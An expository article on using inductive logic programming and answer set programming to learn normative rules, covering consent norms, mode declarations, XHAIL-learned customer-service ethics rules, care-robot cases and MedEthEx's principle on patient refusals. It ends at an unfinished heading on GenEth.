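# Inductive logic programming for learning normative rules

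## Norms as logic programs, and what it means to learn one

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learner receives examples and background knowledge (facts and rules that it does not have to learn) and searches for further rules that, together with the background knowledge, account for the examples. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. Much of its early use was in science. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes work from 1992 that used ILP to learn how to tell from chemical structure which of two drugs is more active. Researchers have since applied ILP to norms, meaning obligations, prohibitions and ethical principles.

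People wrote norms as logic by hand before they used programs to learn them. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, trace the idea of encoding norms in logic to the 1950s and name the encoding of part of the British Nationality Act by Robert Kowalski and others as the first notable attempt. A programmer can encode a rule by hand when a text states it, but codes of conduct often leave the rule unstated. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, wanted a customer-service chatbot to respect principles such as confidentiality and honesty, and argued that no expert could write down in advance all the intermediate rules that connect those words to particular replies. People can still often judge a particular reply, and ILP offers a way to learn rules from such judgments.

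### One norm as a program

Take the norm "do not disclose client data unless the client consents". Most of the work on learning norms uses answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming in which the norm and two acts look like this:

```
discloses(a1).
discloses(a2).
consented(a2).

violation(A) :- discloses(A), not consented(A).
```

The first three lines are facts: acts a1 and a2 both disclose client data, and the client whose data a2 discloses has consented to it. The last line is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letter stands for any act. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body.

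The word `not` expresses negation as failure: `not consented(A)` holds whenever the program cannot derive `consented(A)`, so a missing record is treated as a lack of consent. This is the cautious default for confidentiality. It is less obviously right for the nursing-home robot in Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, which should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. Their program represents a user as undressed by omitting the fact that they are dressed, so a robot with a failed sensor would keep the curtains shut for someone fully clothed. ASP also has a strong negation, written `-consented(A)`, which holds only when the program derives that the client did not consent. A rule with strong negation in its body would be a weaker norm, because it would apply only to disclosures the client had expressly refused.

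A solver is software that works out what follows from a program and returns the results as answer sets. An answer set is a set of atoms (statements such as `violation(a1)`). To test whether a set M is an answer set, we replace the variables in the rules with the actual acts, remove every rule whose body contains `not p` for some p in M, and delete the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. The resulting program has no negation, so it has exactly one smallest set of consequences. If that set equals M, M is an answer set. For example, M could be the three facts above plus `violation(a1)`. The rule for a2 is then removed because `consented(a2)` is in M, and the rule for a1 becomes `violation(a1) :- discloses(a1)`. The consequences are the three facts and `violation(a1)`, so M is an answer set.

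This program has one answer set, but other programs have several or none. Dovier and his co-authors use several answer sets to represent vagueness in the Italian Criminal Code, where the distinction between snatch theft and robbery depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. No statute sets a measure of adherence, so their program produces one answer set for each level. If a photograph shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, they add a line to the program that rules out some of the levels.

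### Why norms need exceptions

Rules without negation are monotonic, which means that new facts and rules can add conclusions but never remove them. Exceptions do remove conclusions. For example, adding the fact `consented(a1)` to the program above removes `violation(a1)`. Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP for this reason, since they regard ethical rules as defaults that hold until something defeats them.

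Criminal law has rules with the same structure. Dovier and colleagues encode snatch theft as a theft with violence to the object and `not person_violence(R, V)`, where R is the offender and V the victim. Violence to the person changes the verdict to robbery rather than excusing the offender. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In the full rule for the curtains, the robot opens them on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them after all.

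An "unless" statement covers only the case where the exception does not hold. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is elsewhere, but leaves open what she does in Rome. Troquard and colleagues point out that the speaker can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. On this reading, the norm about client data forbids disclosure without consent but does not by itself permit disclosure with consent. Likewise, once the client has consented, the ASP rule derives no violation, but another rule, such as one about disclosure to a competitor, still might.

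An obligation that stands beside a conditional permission to do the opposite is a standard example of a normative conflict, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes. Negation as failure gives the programmer a way to settle such a conflict inside the rule. It is convenient to collect the exceptions under a name of their own:

```
violation(A) :- discloses(A), not excused(A).
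excused(A)   :- consented(A).
excused(A)   :- court_order(A).
```

A later exception is then one more line, and the norm itself stays as it was.

### Obligation, violation, constraint

Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has separate operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. ASP has none of these built in, so anyone writing a norm as a program has to choose how to represent it. In the next three lines, `A` ranges over acts an agent might perform, and `done(A)` means the agent has performed `A`.

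```
obliged(omit(A)) :- discloses(A), not consented(A).
violation(A)     :- done(A), discloses(A), not consented(A).
:- done(A), discloses(A), not consented(A).
```

The line with the head `obliged(omit(A))` derives an obligation, which holds before anyone acts and whether or not anyone complies. The curtain program also derives obligations. When an undressed and distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, its answer set contains the obligation to open them, which a planning module can then use. An obligation to keep them shut is a separate atom, so the absence of an obligation to open them is not a prohibition.

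With `violation(A)` in the head, the program classifies an act after the fact. The chatbot's starting rule does this by deriving `unethical(V)` for any incorrect answer V. A program can also use both forms. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) studies institutions, which are formal rule sets that state which events count as which actions and what participants may or must do. A fixed part of the program generates a violation whenever someone does something that is not permitted or fails to fulfill an obligation, so the learner can work on the permissions and obligations, and the violations follow from them.

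The last line has no head, which makes it a hard constraint. The solver discards every candidate answer set in which its body is true. This suits a program that chooses what to do next, because it rules out every plan containing a forbidden disclosure. It fails once such a disclosure has happened. If `done(a1)` is a fact and the client of a1 never consented, every candidate contains the breach, so the program has no answer set. It then can't derive a violation for a1, a verdict on any other act, or a duty to inform the client whose data leaked.

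Duties that arise when another duty is breached are the classic difficulty here. In a standard example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. Standard deontic logic yields both an obligation to tell them and an obligation not to. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, still represent norms as constraints, but add an exception. The constraint that Jones must go stops applying once the program derives that he does not go, and the only answer set left is one in which he stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.

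So a constraint can survive a breach if its author has included the condition under which it lapses. In the more explicit version of the program, that condition is an atom, `ignore_obligation`, which serves much the same purpose as a violation atom. Gupta and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach needs no notion of violation. They object to an older proposal by Alan Anderson, which defined an obligation as something whose breach leads to a sanction, because nobody attaches a sanction to "be kind to strangers". This is a fair objection to relying on sanctions, but it has little force against simply recording that someone broke a norm. Such a record is useful for learning from verdicts, because the verdict on a case then corresponds to an atom that the learned rule has to derive.

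### The learning task

Cropper and Dumančić define the basic task by three sets: background knowledge B, positive examples E+ and negative examples E−. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that is both complete and consistent. H is complete if B and H together entail every example in E+, and consistent if they entail none in E−. A language bias restricts the rules that H may contain, since the search could otherwise go on forever. Designers usually state this bias through mode declarations, which are templates for the heads and bodies of rules.

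Here is a task small enough to solve by hand. A compliance officer has judged five acts.

| Act | Discloses client data | Recipient outside the firm | Client consented | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | yes | yes | no | violation |
| a2 | yes | yes | yes | no violation |
| a3 | no | no | no | no violation |
| a4 | no | yes | no | no violation |
| a5 | yes | no | no | violation |

B contains a fact for every "yes" in the middle columns, and negation as failure takes care of every "no". E+ consists of `violation(a1)` and `violation(a5)`, E− of the same atom for a2, a3 and a4. Let the language bias allow one rule, with `violation(A)` as its head and any combination of three conditions in its body. There are seven such rules. (Strictly, each body also needs the atom `act(A)`, to tie the variable to an act.)

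```
h1: violation(A) :- discloses(A).
h2: violation(A) :- external(A).
h3: violation(A) :- not consented(A).
h4: violation(A) :- discloses(A), external(A).
h5: violation(A) :- discloses(A), not consented(A).
h6: violation(A) :- external(A), not consented(A).
h7: violation(A) :- discloses(A), external(A), not consented(A).
```

Act a1 meets all three conditions, so every candidate covers it. The client in a2 had consented, which eliminates h1, h2 and h4, because they ignore consent and derive a violation. Act a3, which might be a lunch invitation to a colleague, contains no client data and has no client's approval, so it eliminates h3. Act a4, a price list sent to an outsider, eliminates h6. The remaining rules, h5 and h7, differ only in whether disclosure inside the firm is a breach. The officer judged a5 a violation, but h7 does not derive `violation(a5)`, so only h5, the original norm,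 remains. Without a5, both rules would have fitted the judgments equally well, and the norm's scope would have depended on whether the learner prefers shorter or longer rules.

Dovier and colleagues describe two definitions of "entails" for programs with several answer sets. Under brave reasoning, H succeeds if at least one answer set contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Under cautious reasoning, every answer set must do so. In a snatching case where the level of adherence is uncertain, a brave learner can accept a rule that makes the court's verdict one possible outcome, while a cautious learner needs a rule that yields the verdict at every level. ILASP, the ILP system they used, requires at least one suitable answer set per example, whereas Corapi and his colleagues required every answer set to be suitable. The two definitions are equivalent for a program with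 a single answer set, such as the one about the five acts.

The chatbot shows the same process with cases that arrive one at a time. The trainer first entered a reply that promoted a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and marked it unethical. The learning tool began with a rule that made any answer unethical. An acceptable reply with evidence behind it forced a narrower rule, and after the fourth case there were two:

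```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
```

Despite its name, `not_SupportEvidence` is an ordinary predicate that the trainer has to supply. A reply therefore passes if the program has no information about its evidence, whereas an act without a consent record fails under the norm on client data. In the fourth case, the trainer also accepted a reply that exploited emotions but spread no false belief, so no consistent rule can condemn exploiting emotions as such. Yet the designers list manipulation through fear or rage among the practices the chatbot should avoid. They gave the learner one predicate for exploiting emotions and none to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

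### Norms that change over time

Consent can come and go, and a permission that depends on it comes and goes as well. Researchers call such a changeable property a fluent, and they reason about fluents with the event calculus, a logical account of which events start and end them. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, give a simple version with two general rules, shown here with longer variable names:

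```
holdsAt(Fluent,Step+1) :- time(Step), initiatedAt(Fluent,Step).
holdsAt(Fluent,Step+1) :- time(Step), holdsAt(Fluent,Step),
                          not terminatedAt(Fluent,Step).
```

A fluent starts to hold one step after something initiates it and holds until something terminates it. Negation as failure makes it persist, so no one has to record at every moment that it still holds. For example, if consent initiates the permission to disclose and withdrawal of consent terminates it, a client who consents at time 2 and withdraws at time 5 gives a permission that holds at times 3, 4 and 5. A disclosure at time 4 is permitted, but one at time 7 is a breach. The general rules for how fluents start, persist and stop are part of the background knowledge, and the learner has to find the conditions that start and stop a particular permission or obligation.

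### What the learner receives, and why researchers chose ILP

A verdict on a single act, as in the two tasks above, is the simplest kind of example. Much of the work on ethical principles instead uses pairs of actions, judged against each other. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx and EthEl, which deal with dilemmas in medicine and elder care, as systems that learn a relation `supersedes(A1,A2)`, meaning that action A1 is preferable to action A2. GenEth, a later system by the same designers, applies ILP to further domains. The drug research of 1992 also used pairs, in which one compound was more active than the other. A comparison is often easier to obtain than an absolute verdict, but it is less informative because the better of two actions may still be wrong.

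Designers of institutions work with use cases. A use case pairs a trace, which is a time-ordered record of events, with the outcome the designer expects, such as a certain violation occurring or a certain permission no longer holding. The designer can leave parts of the trace or the outcome unspecified. Traces can also come from logs of what people or machines did, which don't include an expected outcome. Because these logs don't show which conduct was required, someone has to label the compliant runs or assume that the agents mostly kept to the norm.

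The case for using ILP on such material rests on three claims, each of which needs testing. They concern how many examples ILP needs, how readable the learned rules are, and how it handles exceptions.

Ethical cases with verdicts are scarce, and Dyoub and colleagues argue that ILP needs far fewer of them than statistical learning does. Cropper and Dumančić report that ILP systems often generalise from a single example. In the task above, five verdicts were enough only because the language bias had already limited the possibilities to seven rules. With a larger vocabulary, the learner needs more verdicts or a stronger preference among the rules that fit them. Choosing predicates therefore replaces some of the work of collecting cases, but the number of verdicts a realistic vocabulary requires is still unknown.

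Some experimental evidence that learned rules are readable comes from outside ethics. Muggleton and colleagues found in 2018 that participants could not work out a relational concept from the data on their own, but could apply the definition that an ILP system had produced. The experiment did not test whether readers notice when a legible rule is the wrong norm. Readable rules also make it possible to record where each one came from, which would be difficult with a table of numerical weights. Dovier and colleagues encoded the articles of the criminal code by hand, learned further rules from earlier judgments, and marked each learned rule, because earlier judgments in Italy serve as suggestions and do not become part of the code. A user can then see whether an outcome depends on the statute alone. Dyoub and colleagues hold that the body of a learned rule causes its head, but the definition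 of the task does not support this, because a complete and consistent hypothesis only has to reproduce the verdicts, and the judges may have had other reasons for them.

A rule states an exception as a condition with `not` in front of it. This condition shows exactly where the norm stops applying, and people can dispute it without disputing the rest of the rule. The learner can find an exception only if the vocabulary has a predicate for it and some case exhibits it. It could not have learned the exception for a court order from the five acts, because none of them involved a court.

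## How background knowledge and rule templates fix what can be learned

The learner could have found the exception for court-ordered disclosures only if the designer had allowed rules that mention court orders, even if its examples had included a verdict on such a disclosure. Designers use mode declarations to specify which facts a norm may depend on before the learner processes any cases.

### How a mode declaration works

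Here are mode declarations for a slightly richer version of the norm on client data, in which each act of disclosure concerns a particular client and goes through a particular medium:

```
modeh(1, violation(+act)).
modeb(1, discloses(+act, -client)).
modeb(1, sent_by(+act, #medium)).
modeb(1, not consented(+client)).
```

`modeh` marks a template for the head of a rule and `modeb` a template for a condition in its body. The number is the recall, which limits how often a rule may use the template; an asterisk in its place removes the limit. The words `act`, `client` and `medium` are types, and the sign before each type determines what can stand in that position. A plus sign calls for an input variable, which must already occur in the head or in an earlier condition. A minus sign calls for an output variable, which can introduce something new. A hash sign calls for a constant, the name of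 a particular thing. These templates allow, among others, the following rule:

```
violation(A) :- discloses(A,C), sent_by(A,email), not consented(C).
```

The act A comes from the head, the first condition introduces the client C, and the last condition concerns that same client's consent. The types prevent the learner from testing rules in which an act gives consent.

The signs and the recall also affect which norms can be learned. Without the hash sign, no rule could single out email. A hash sign before `client` would let the learner write a rule that protects only one named client. If the template for studies had a recall of 1, the learner could not learn the norm that a health claim needs two independent studies to support it.

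In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi used rule templates called mode declarations to learn what breaches a company's code of ethics. The learner takes its hypothesis from L(M), the set of rules allowed by a set of mode declarations M. A rule belongs to L(M) if its head comes from a head declaration and every condition in its body comes from a body declaration. A predicate without a body declaration therefore cannot appear in the body of a learned rule, even if every verdict depends on it.

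A predicate without a template can still affect the learned rules indirectly, if a background rule uses it to define another predicate that has one. Some ILP systems can invent predicates, but they have to define these in terms of the predicates they already have, so invention cannot make up for a fact that nobody recorded.

### From "honesty" to a rule about slogans

Dyoub and colleagues wanted to help managers check employees' replies to customers against the company's code. In one code they quote, a company promises correspondence that is "easy to understand, professional and accurate". Words like these have an open texture, meaning that their definitions do not settle in advance which situations they cover.

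In their main example, a customer asks about a product. The employee answers that it is environmentally friendly and that this makes it better than the competitors' versions. Dyoub and colleagues stipulate that the remark is irrelevant in this case, and they classify it as a breach of honesty. They describe the reply to the learner like this:

```
ask(customer, infoabout(productx)).
answer(environmentallyFriendly).
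sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly).
not_relevant(environmentallyFriendly).
```

Four more answers, `xxx`, `yyy`, `zzz` and `eee`, are placeholders with no text. The first two are irrelevant and are sensitive slogans, while the other two are relevant and contain no sensitive slogan. Two background rules use negation as failure to fill gaps in the record. An answer counts as irrelevant unless the program can derive that it is relevant, and as free of sensitive slogans unless the program can derive that it contains one.

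The three positive examples are that `environmentallyFriendly`, `xxx` and `yyy` are unethical, and the two negative examples are that `zzz` and `eee` are not. The only head template is `unethical(+answer)`. The body templates cover `sensitiveSlogan`, `relevant` and their opposites, each applied to an answer.

The learner was XHAIL, a system that Oliver Ray described in 2009. It works in three phases.

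The first phase is abductive, meaning that XHAIL looks for facts that, if true, would explain the examples. These facts must be instances of the head template, and here they are the three positive verdicts. The phase requires more work when the examples concern a consequence of the missing rule, for instance when the designer has recorded violations and the learner has to find the obligations that were breached.

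In the deductive phase, XHAIL builds a rule for each of these facts, with every condition that the templates allow and the background knowledge supports. Ten instances of the body templates are true, two for each answer, and only two of the ten concern the slogan:

```
unethical(environmentallyFriendly) :-
    sensitiveSlogan(environmentallyFriendly),
    not_relevant(environmentallyFriendly).
```

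The answers `xxx` and `yyy` yield rules of the same form. The three rules together form the Kernel Set in Ray's method. XHAIL then replaces the names with a variable, which makes the rules identical.

The inductive phase is a search for the smallest part of the Kernel Set that still fits all the examples. XHAIL gives each rule and each condition a switch. With plainer names than XHAIL's own, the program begins like this:

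```
unethical(V) :- keep_rule, slogan_ok(V), relevance_ok(V).
slogan_ok(V) :- keep_slogan, sensitiveSlogan(V).
slogan_ok(V) :- answer(V), not keep_slogan.
```

Two similar lines define `relevance_ok`, with a switch of their own. When `keep_slogan` is on, `slogan_ok` holds only for sensitive slogans. When it is off, `slogan_ok` holds for every answer, so the condition no longer matters. Choosing a rule has now become another abductive problem, in which XHAIL looks for the smallest set of switches that it must turn on to explain the examples. Dyoub and colleagues report that it turned on all three switches, although either condition alone would have fitted the five examples. The result was:

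```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The condition `answer(V)` comes from the type in the head template. The run took 1.671 seconds on a laptop, including 0.987 seconds for loading and 0.055 for the inductive phase.

Dyoub and colleagues then gave XHAIL the first case and two more together. In one new case, an employee tells a client about another client without checking for authorisation, and in the other, an employee criticises a competitor. XHAIL learned three rules in 9.391 seconds, including 8.809 seconds in the inductive phase. It processes all the positive examples at once and has to start again when someone adds a case. For the chatbot that learned its rules one case at a time, Dyoub and colleagues used ILED, a learner that revises the rules it already has.

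### Changing the vocabulary while keeping the verdicts

In the slogan task, the background knowledge records what the customer asked, but learned rules cannot use the `ask` predicate because it has no body template. Relevance is normally a relation between a question and an answer, but in this program it is a label that a person has attached to the answer alone. If a second customer asked about the product's effect on the environment, the same slogan would be relevant in one conversation and irrelevant in the other, which the fact `relevant(environmentallyFriendly)` cannot represent. Templates such as `asked_about(+conversation, -topic)` and `concerns(+answer, +topic)` would let the learner connect the verdict to the question, but would require more facts for every case.

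Now suppose that the designer had left out relevance altogether. XHAIL's Kernel Set would contain a single condition, and only one rule in L(M) would fit:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V).
```

The rule reproduces all five verdicts, so the designer would get no warning that anything is missing. Yet it also applies to an employee who, when a customer asks, truthfully says that a product is environmentally friendly. If someone adds that exchange as a sixth case and judges it acceptable, the learner can't find a rule that fits all six, because the remaining vocabulary describes the new reply and the original slogan identically, though their verdicts are opposite. The designer can infer from this failure that a predicate is missing, but not which one. A hash sign in the head template, as in `unethical(#answer)`, would remove even this warning, because the learner could then list the unethical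 replies by name.

Adding an irrelevant predicate creates a different problem. Let the designer add a template `before_noon(+answer)`, and suppose that the three unethical replies happened to go out in the morning and the other two in the afternoon. The deductive phase now puts `before_noon(V)` into every kernel rule, and this rule fits all five verdicts:

```
unethical(V) :- before_noon(V).
```

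It is as short as the rule about sensitive slogans, so a preference for short rules does not exclude it. One acceptable reply sent in the morning would rule it out, but such coincidences are common with so few cases. If a coin toss decided whether a predicate was true of each reply, the chance that it matched the five verdicts exactly, or was exactly their opposite, would be 1/16. If the templates include twenty independent predicates of this kind and their negations, the chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. A designer who worries about leaving out a predicate therefore can't solve the problem by including them all, unless there are many more judged cases.

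### Moral judgments inside the predicates

The predicates in the slogan task express judgments. Someone had to decide that "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan and that it was irrelevant. Before any learning takes place, Dyoub and colleagues explain that it is unethical to attract customers with sensitive but irrelevant slogans, and the learned rule has exactly these two conditions. So XHAIL combined two judgments that its users had already made, and users must make both again for every new reply before the rule can apply to it.

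The word "honesty" does not occur in the program. The head of the rule is `unethical(V)`, and only the person who judged the reply knows that honesty was the principle involved. A head template such as `breaches(+answer, #principle)` would have recorded the principle.

The rule about competitors contains a more debatable judgment. In that case, a customer mentions a slightly cheaper product from another company, and the employee replies that the other company uses substandard materials. Dyoub and colleagues suppose that this is true and still judge the reply unethical, because they consider it unprofessional to speak badly of competitors. XHAIL learned:

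```
unethical(giveinfo(V1,V2)) :- context(competitor(V2)), badinfo(V1),
                              info(V1), company(V2).
```

The predicate `badinfo` covers slander, fair criticism and a warning that the rival product may catch fire. The rule has no condition to tell them apart, so an employee who gave the warning would breach the rule, even though a customer about to buy the cheaper product would presumably want to hear the warning.

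Dyoub and colleagues make a similar objection to the logic programs that Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote for moral doctrines. In those programs, the programmer states whether a killing is intentional. Dyoub and colleagues object that this leaves out the actual moral reasoning, namely what makes an act intentional. By the same standard, the slogan program leaves out what makes a remark irrelevant. Dyoub and colleagues also complain that Pereira and Saptawijaya need a new program for each case. The approach of Dyoub and colleagues does better here, since one learned rule applies to any reply with the right labels, but the first objection still applies to the labels.

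The best defence of these labels is that people can see them. In their 2020 paper on logic programming and machine ethics, Dyoub and colleagues argue that justified trust in a system requires both verified ethical behaviour and an ability to explain its decisions. In *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues describe a 2021 prototype that monitors customer-service chats using a multi-agent system (MAS), a set of programs that pass messages to one another. In one example, a customer asks for the features of ProductX and is told that it is environmentally friendly. One program translates the reply into a fact, and another applies the slogan rule.

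The knowledge base classifies the reply as a sensitive slogan but contains nothing about its relevance. By negation as failure, the program treats the reply as irrelevant and derives that it is unethical. Adding the fact that the reply is relevant blocks this conclusion. Since the system displays the reason along with the verdict, a manager can see that the verdict depends on an assumption of irrelevance. She would have good grounds to reject that assumption, because the customer had asked about features and being environmentally friendly is one. If a statistical classifier made the same assumption, she would have a much harder time finding it.

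Readers can also catch errors in the learned rules. The rule that Dyoub and colleagues print for the confidentiality case is:

```
unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2))) :-
    not_authorized(tell(V1, infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

Taken literally, this rule makes it unethical to tell clients about their own data whenever some other client has no right to that data. The first `V2` is probably a misprint for `V1`. Types can't rule out such a mistake because both variables stand for clients, but a careful reader can notice it.

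This defence has limits. Comparing the facts with the templates can reveal that `ask` has no template, but it can't reveal a consideration that nobody wrote down. Labels also come without reasons, so a reader can't tell from the program whether a slogan was marked sensitive because of a considered view of advertising or one employee's hunch.

In the prototype, a human expert also chooses the vocabulary. Only when the system has no verdict on a reply does it open a form, in which the expert enters background knowledge, mode declarations and examples. A wrong verdict therefore does not prompt anyone to reconsider the predicates. Dyoub and colleagues leave generating mode declarations automatically to future work.

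### Medical cases and the framework of 2026

The group later applied the same method to care robots, where the choice of predicates matters more because a bad rule could injure someone. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a robot called Hal that consults a human teacher about unfamiliar requests. Carla, a care home resident, asks Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave. The teacher wants to know whether Dave is diabetic, because taking his insulin could harm him if he is.

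XHAIL received six judged situations and a single body predicate, `notdiabetic`, which it could use with or without `not`. This leaves three usable bodies: one with no condition on diabetes, one for people known not to be diabetic, and one for everybody else. Only the last fits the judgments:

```
unethical(takeInsulineFrom,V1,V2) :-
    person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1,V2).
```

Hal must therefore not take the insulin unless it has a record that Dave is not diabetic, which is a sensible default. The action's name appears in the rule because the head template requires a constant in that position. If the template had required a variable, the learner could have produced a rule that doing anything to a possible diabetic is unethical, since taking insulin was the only action in the data.

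The templates include nothing about whether Dave agrees to part with the insulin or how urgently Carla needs it. Once Hal knows that Dave is not diabetic, the rule gives no reason against taking his insulin without asking. It also gives no reason to make an exception if Dave is diabetic but has plenty to spare and Carla is in danger. The teacher may well have such considerations in mind, but the learner cannot express them.

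In the second case, Hal learns when not to help residents leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rule makes it unethical for a person to go out at any time when they are positive. In an example from Dyoub and colleagues, a resident named Sara, who tested positive two days ago, asks to go to the gym, and Hal refuses. The printed program supports this conclusion only if a single time step covers several days, because it has no background rule that makes a positive result persist, as a fluent would in the event calculus.

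Such a rule would conflict with the training cases. One resident in the data is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and the teacher has marked that outing as acceptable. If the positive result persisted, this outing would have the same description as the unethical one at time 2. The designer would need another predicate, such as recovery or a negative test, to distinguish them. The learner cannot get the norm right without this knowledge, which is medical rather than ethical.

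None of this work includes a serious test of the learned rules. Lisi (2020), in *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*, describes preliminary tests with a couple of ILP algorithms on customer-service examples. The group tried the 2021 prototype on a small set of similar examples and set up a website to collect more scenarios from the public. The care-robot paper presents ongoing work, and Dyoub and colleagues say that a shortage of training examples is one of their main difficulties. They also had no agreed standard to test against. In the 2021 paper, they point out that one could prove their system behaves correctly once someone has specified what moral customer service is, but such a proof would take the predicates and their labels for granted.

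*Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, February 2026), a review article, is the most recent step. It surveys about two decades of machine ethics and proposes a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience. It suggests that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations in different domains and change over time. The framework extends the approach from one company's code to AI systems in general.

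A couple of medical case studies illustrate the framework's potential, but the abstract contains no evaluation results. Such case studies can show that a method produces a readable rule from a given vocabulary. Testing whether the rule is any good would require people who did not design the predicates to apply them to new cases. The designers could then compare the rule's verdicts with those of independent judges who had seen the cases but not the labels.

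## Learning an ethical principle from judged cases: MedEthEx and GenEth

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe cases by how far each possible action satisfies or violates a handful of duties. These descriptions are more general than a label such as "sensitive slogan", which is useful only in customer service. The Andersons also compared their learned principles with the judgments of ethicists outside the project, which the work on chatbots and care robots did not do.

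Their first program, Jeremy, calculated which action would produce the most net pleasure. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected its underlying theory because that theory could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross's theory that people have several prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a decision procedure and proposed to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

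### Four cases about refusing treatment

MedEthEx deals with one type of dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy.

Each action receives a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. If the refusal will probably lead to severe harm, trying again scores +2 for nonmaleficence and accepting it scores −2. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision is based on a sufficient understanding of the situation and is not distorted by outside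 pressure or by internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

Anderson and colleagues trained the system on four of them. The last three columns give the duty differentials, which are each duty's score for the right action minus its score for the other action.

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
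|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | Medication that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast, which the doctor puts down to depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

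The verdicts came from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. From these cases, MedEthEx learned when one action supersedes another. In the following version, Δ stands for the score of A1 minus the score of A2, and bounds that exclude nothing are left out:

```
supersedes(A1,A2) if
     Δautonomy >= 3
  or Δnonmaleficence >= -1 and Δbeneficence >= -3 and Δautonomy >= -1
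  or Δnonmaleficence >= 1 and Δautonomy >= -2
  or Δbeneficence >= 3 and Δautonomy >= -2
```

Each line is a clause, and any one true clause satisfies the principle. Under the clause `Δautonomy >= 3`, the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm. Together, the clauses mean that the worker should try again if a refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

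This principle settles all 18 cases, which Anderson and colleagues regard as support for their method. Case 1 accounts for much of this result because it combines the greatest possible harm and loss of benefit with a fully autonomous refusal. If accepting the refusal is right there, it should also be right in the eight other cases with a fully autonomous refusal, where less is at stake.

Anderson and colleagues also note that the principle is consistent with Ross's view that harm should weigh more than a loss of benefit. The learner could find this asymmetry only because the verdicts contained it. In case 2, the patient forgoes a small benefit and the ethicists accept his decision. In case 3, a similar loss comes with some harm, and the ethicists do not accept the patient's decision.

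### Could fixed weights do the same?

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply every differential by the weight of its duty and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues state that such weights cannot capture the relationships between the duties, and the four training cases are enough to prove it for their scores. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The total for the right action must be positive in every case:

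```
case 1:  -4n - 4b + 3a > 0
case 2:       - 2b + 2a > 0
case 3:   2n + 2b - 2a > 0
case 4:         4b - 2a > 0
```

Adding twice the inequalities for cases 1 and 2, four times the one for case 3, and the one for case 4 gives 0 > 0, so no choice of weights can fit all four verdicts. If no weight is negative, cases 1 and 3 conflict on their own, since case 1 requires a to be more than 4/3 of n + b and case 3 requires it to be less than n + b.

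The proof depends on the numbers Anderson and colleagues chose for their scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 for autonomy instead of +2, the weights n = 5, b = 3 and a = 4 would reproduce the verdicts of the learned principle in all 18 cases. The definitions of the levels only rank them, so they give no reason to prefer +2 to +8. The learned clauses are less sensitive to this choice, because a new numbering would only require a new cut-off. They also show directly that a fully autonomous refusal overrides everything else, which a reader would have to work out from a list of weights.

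### How GenEth represents a case

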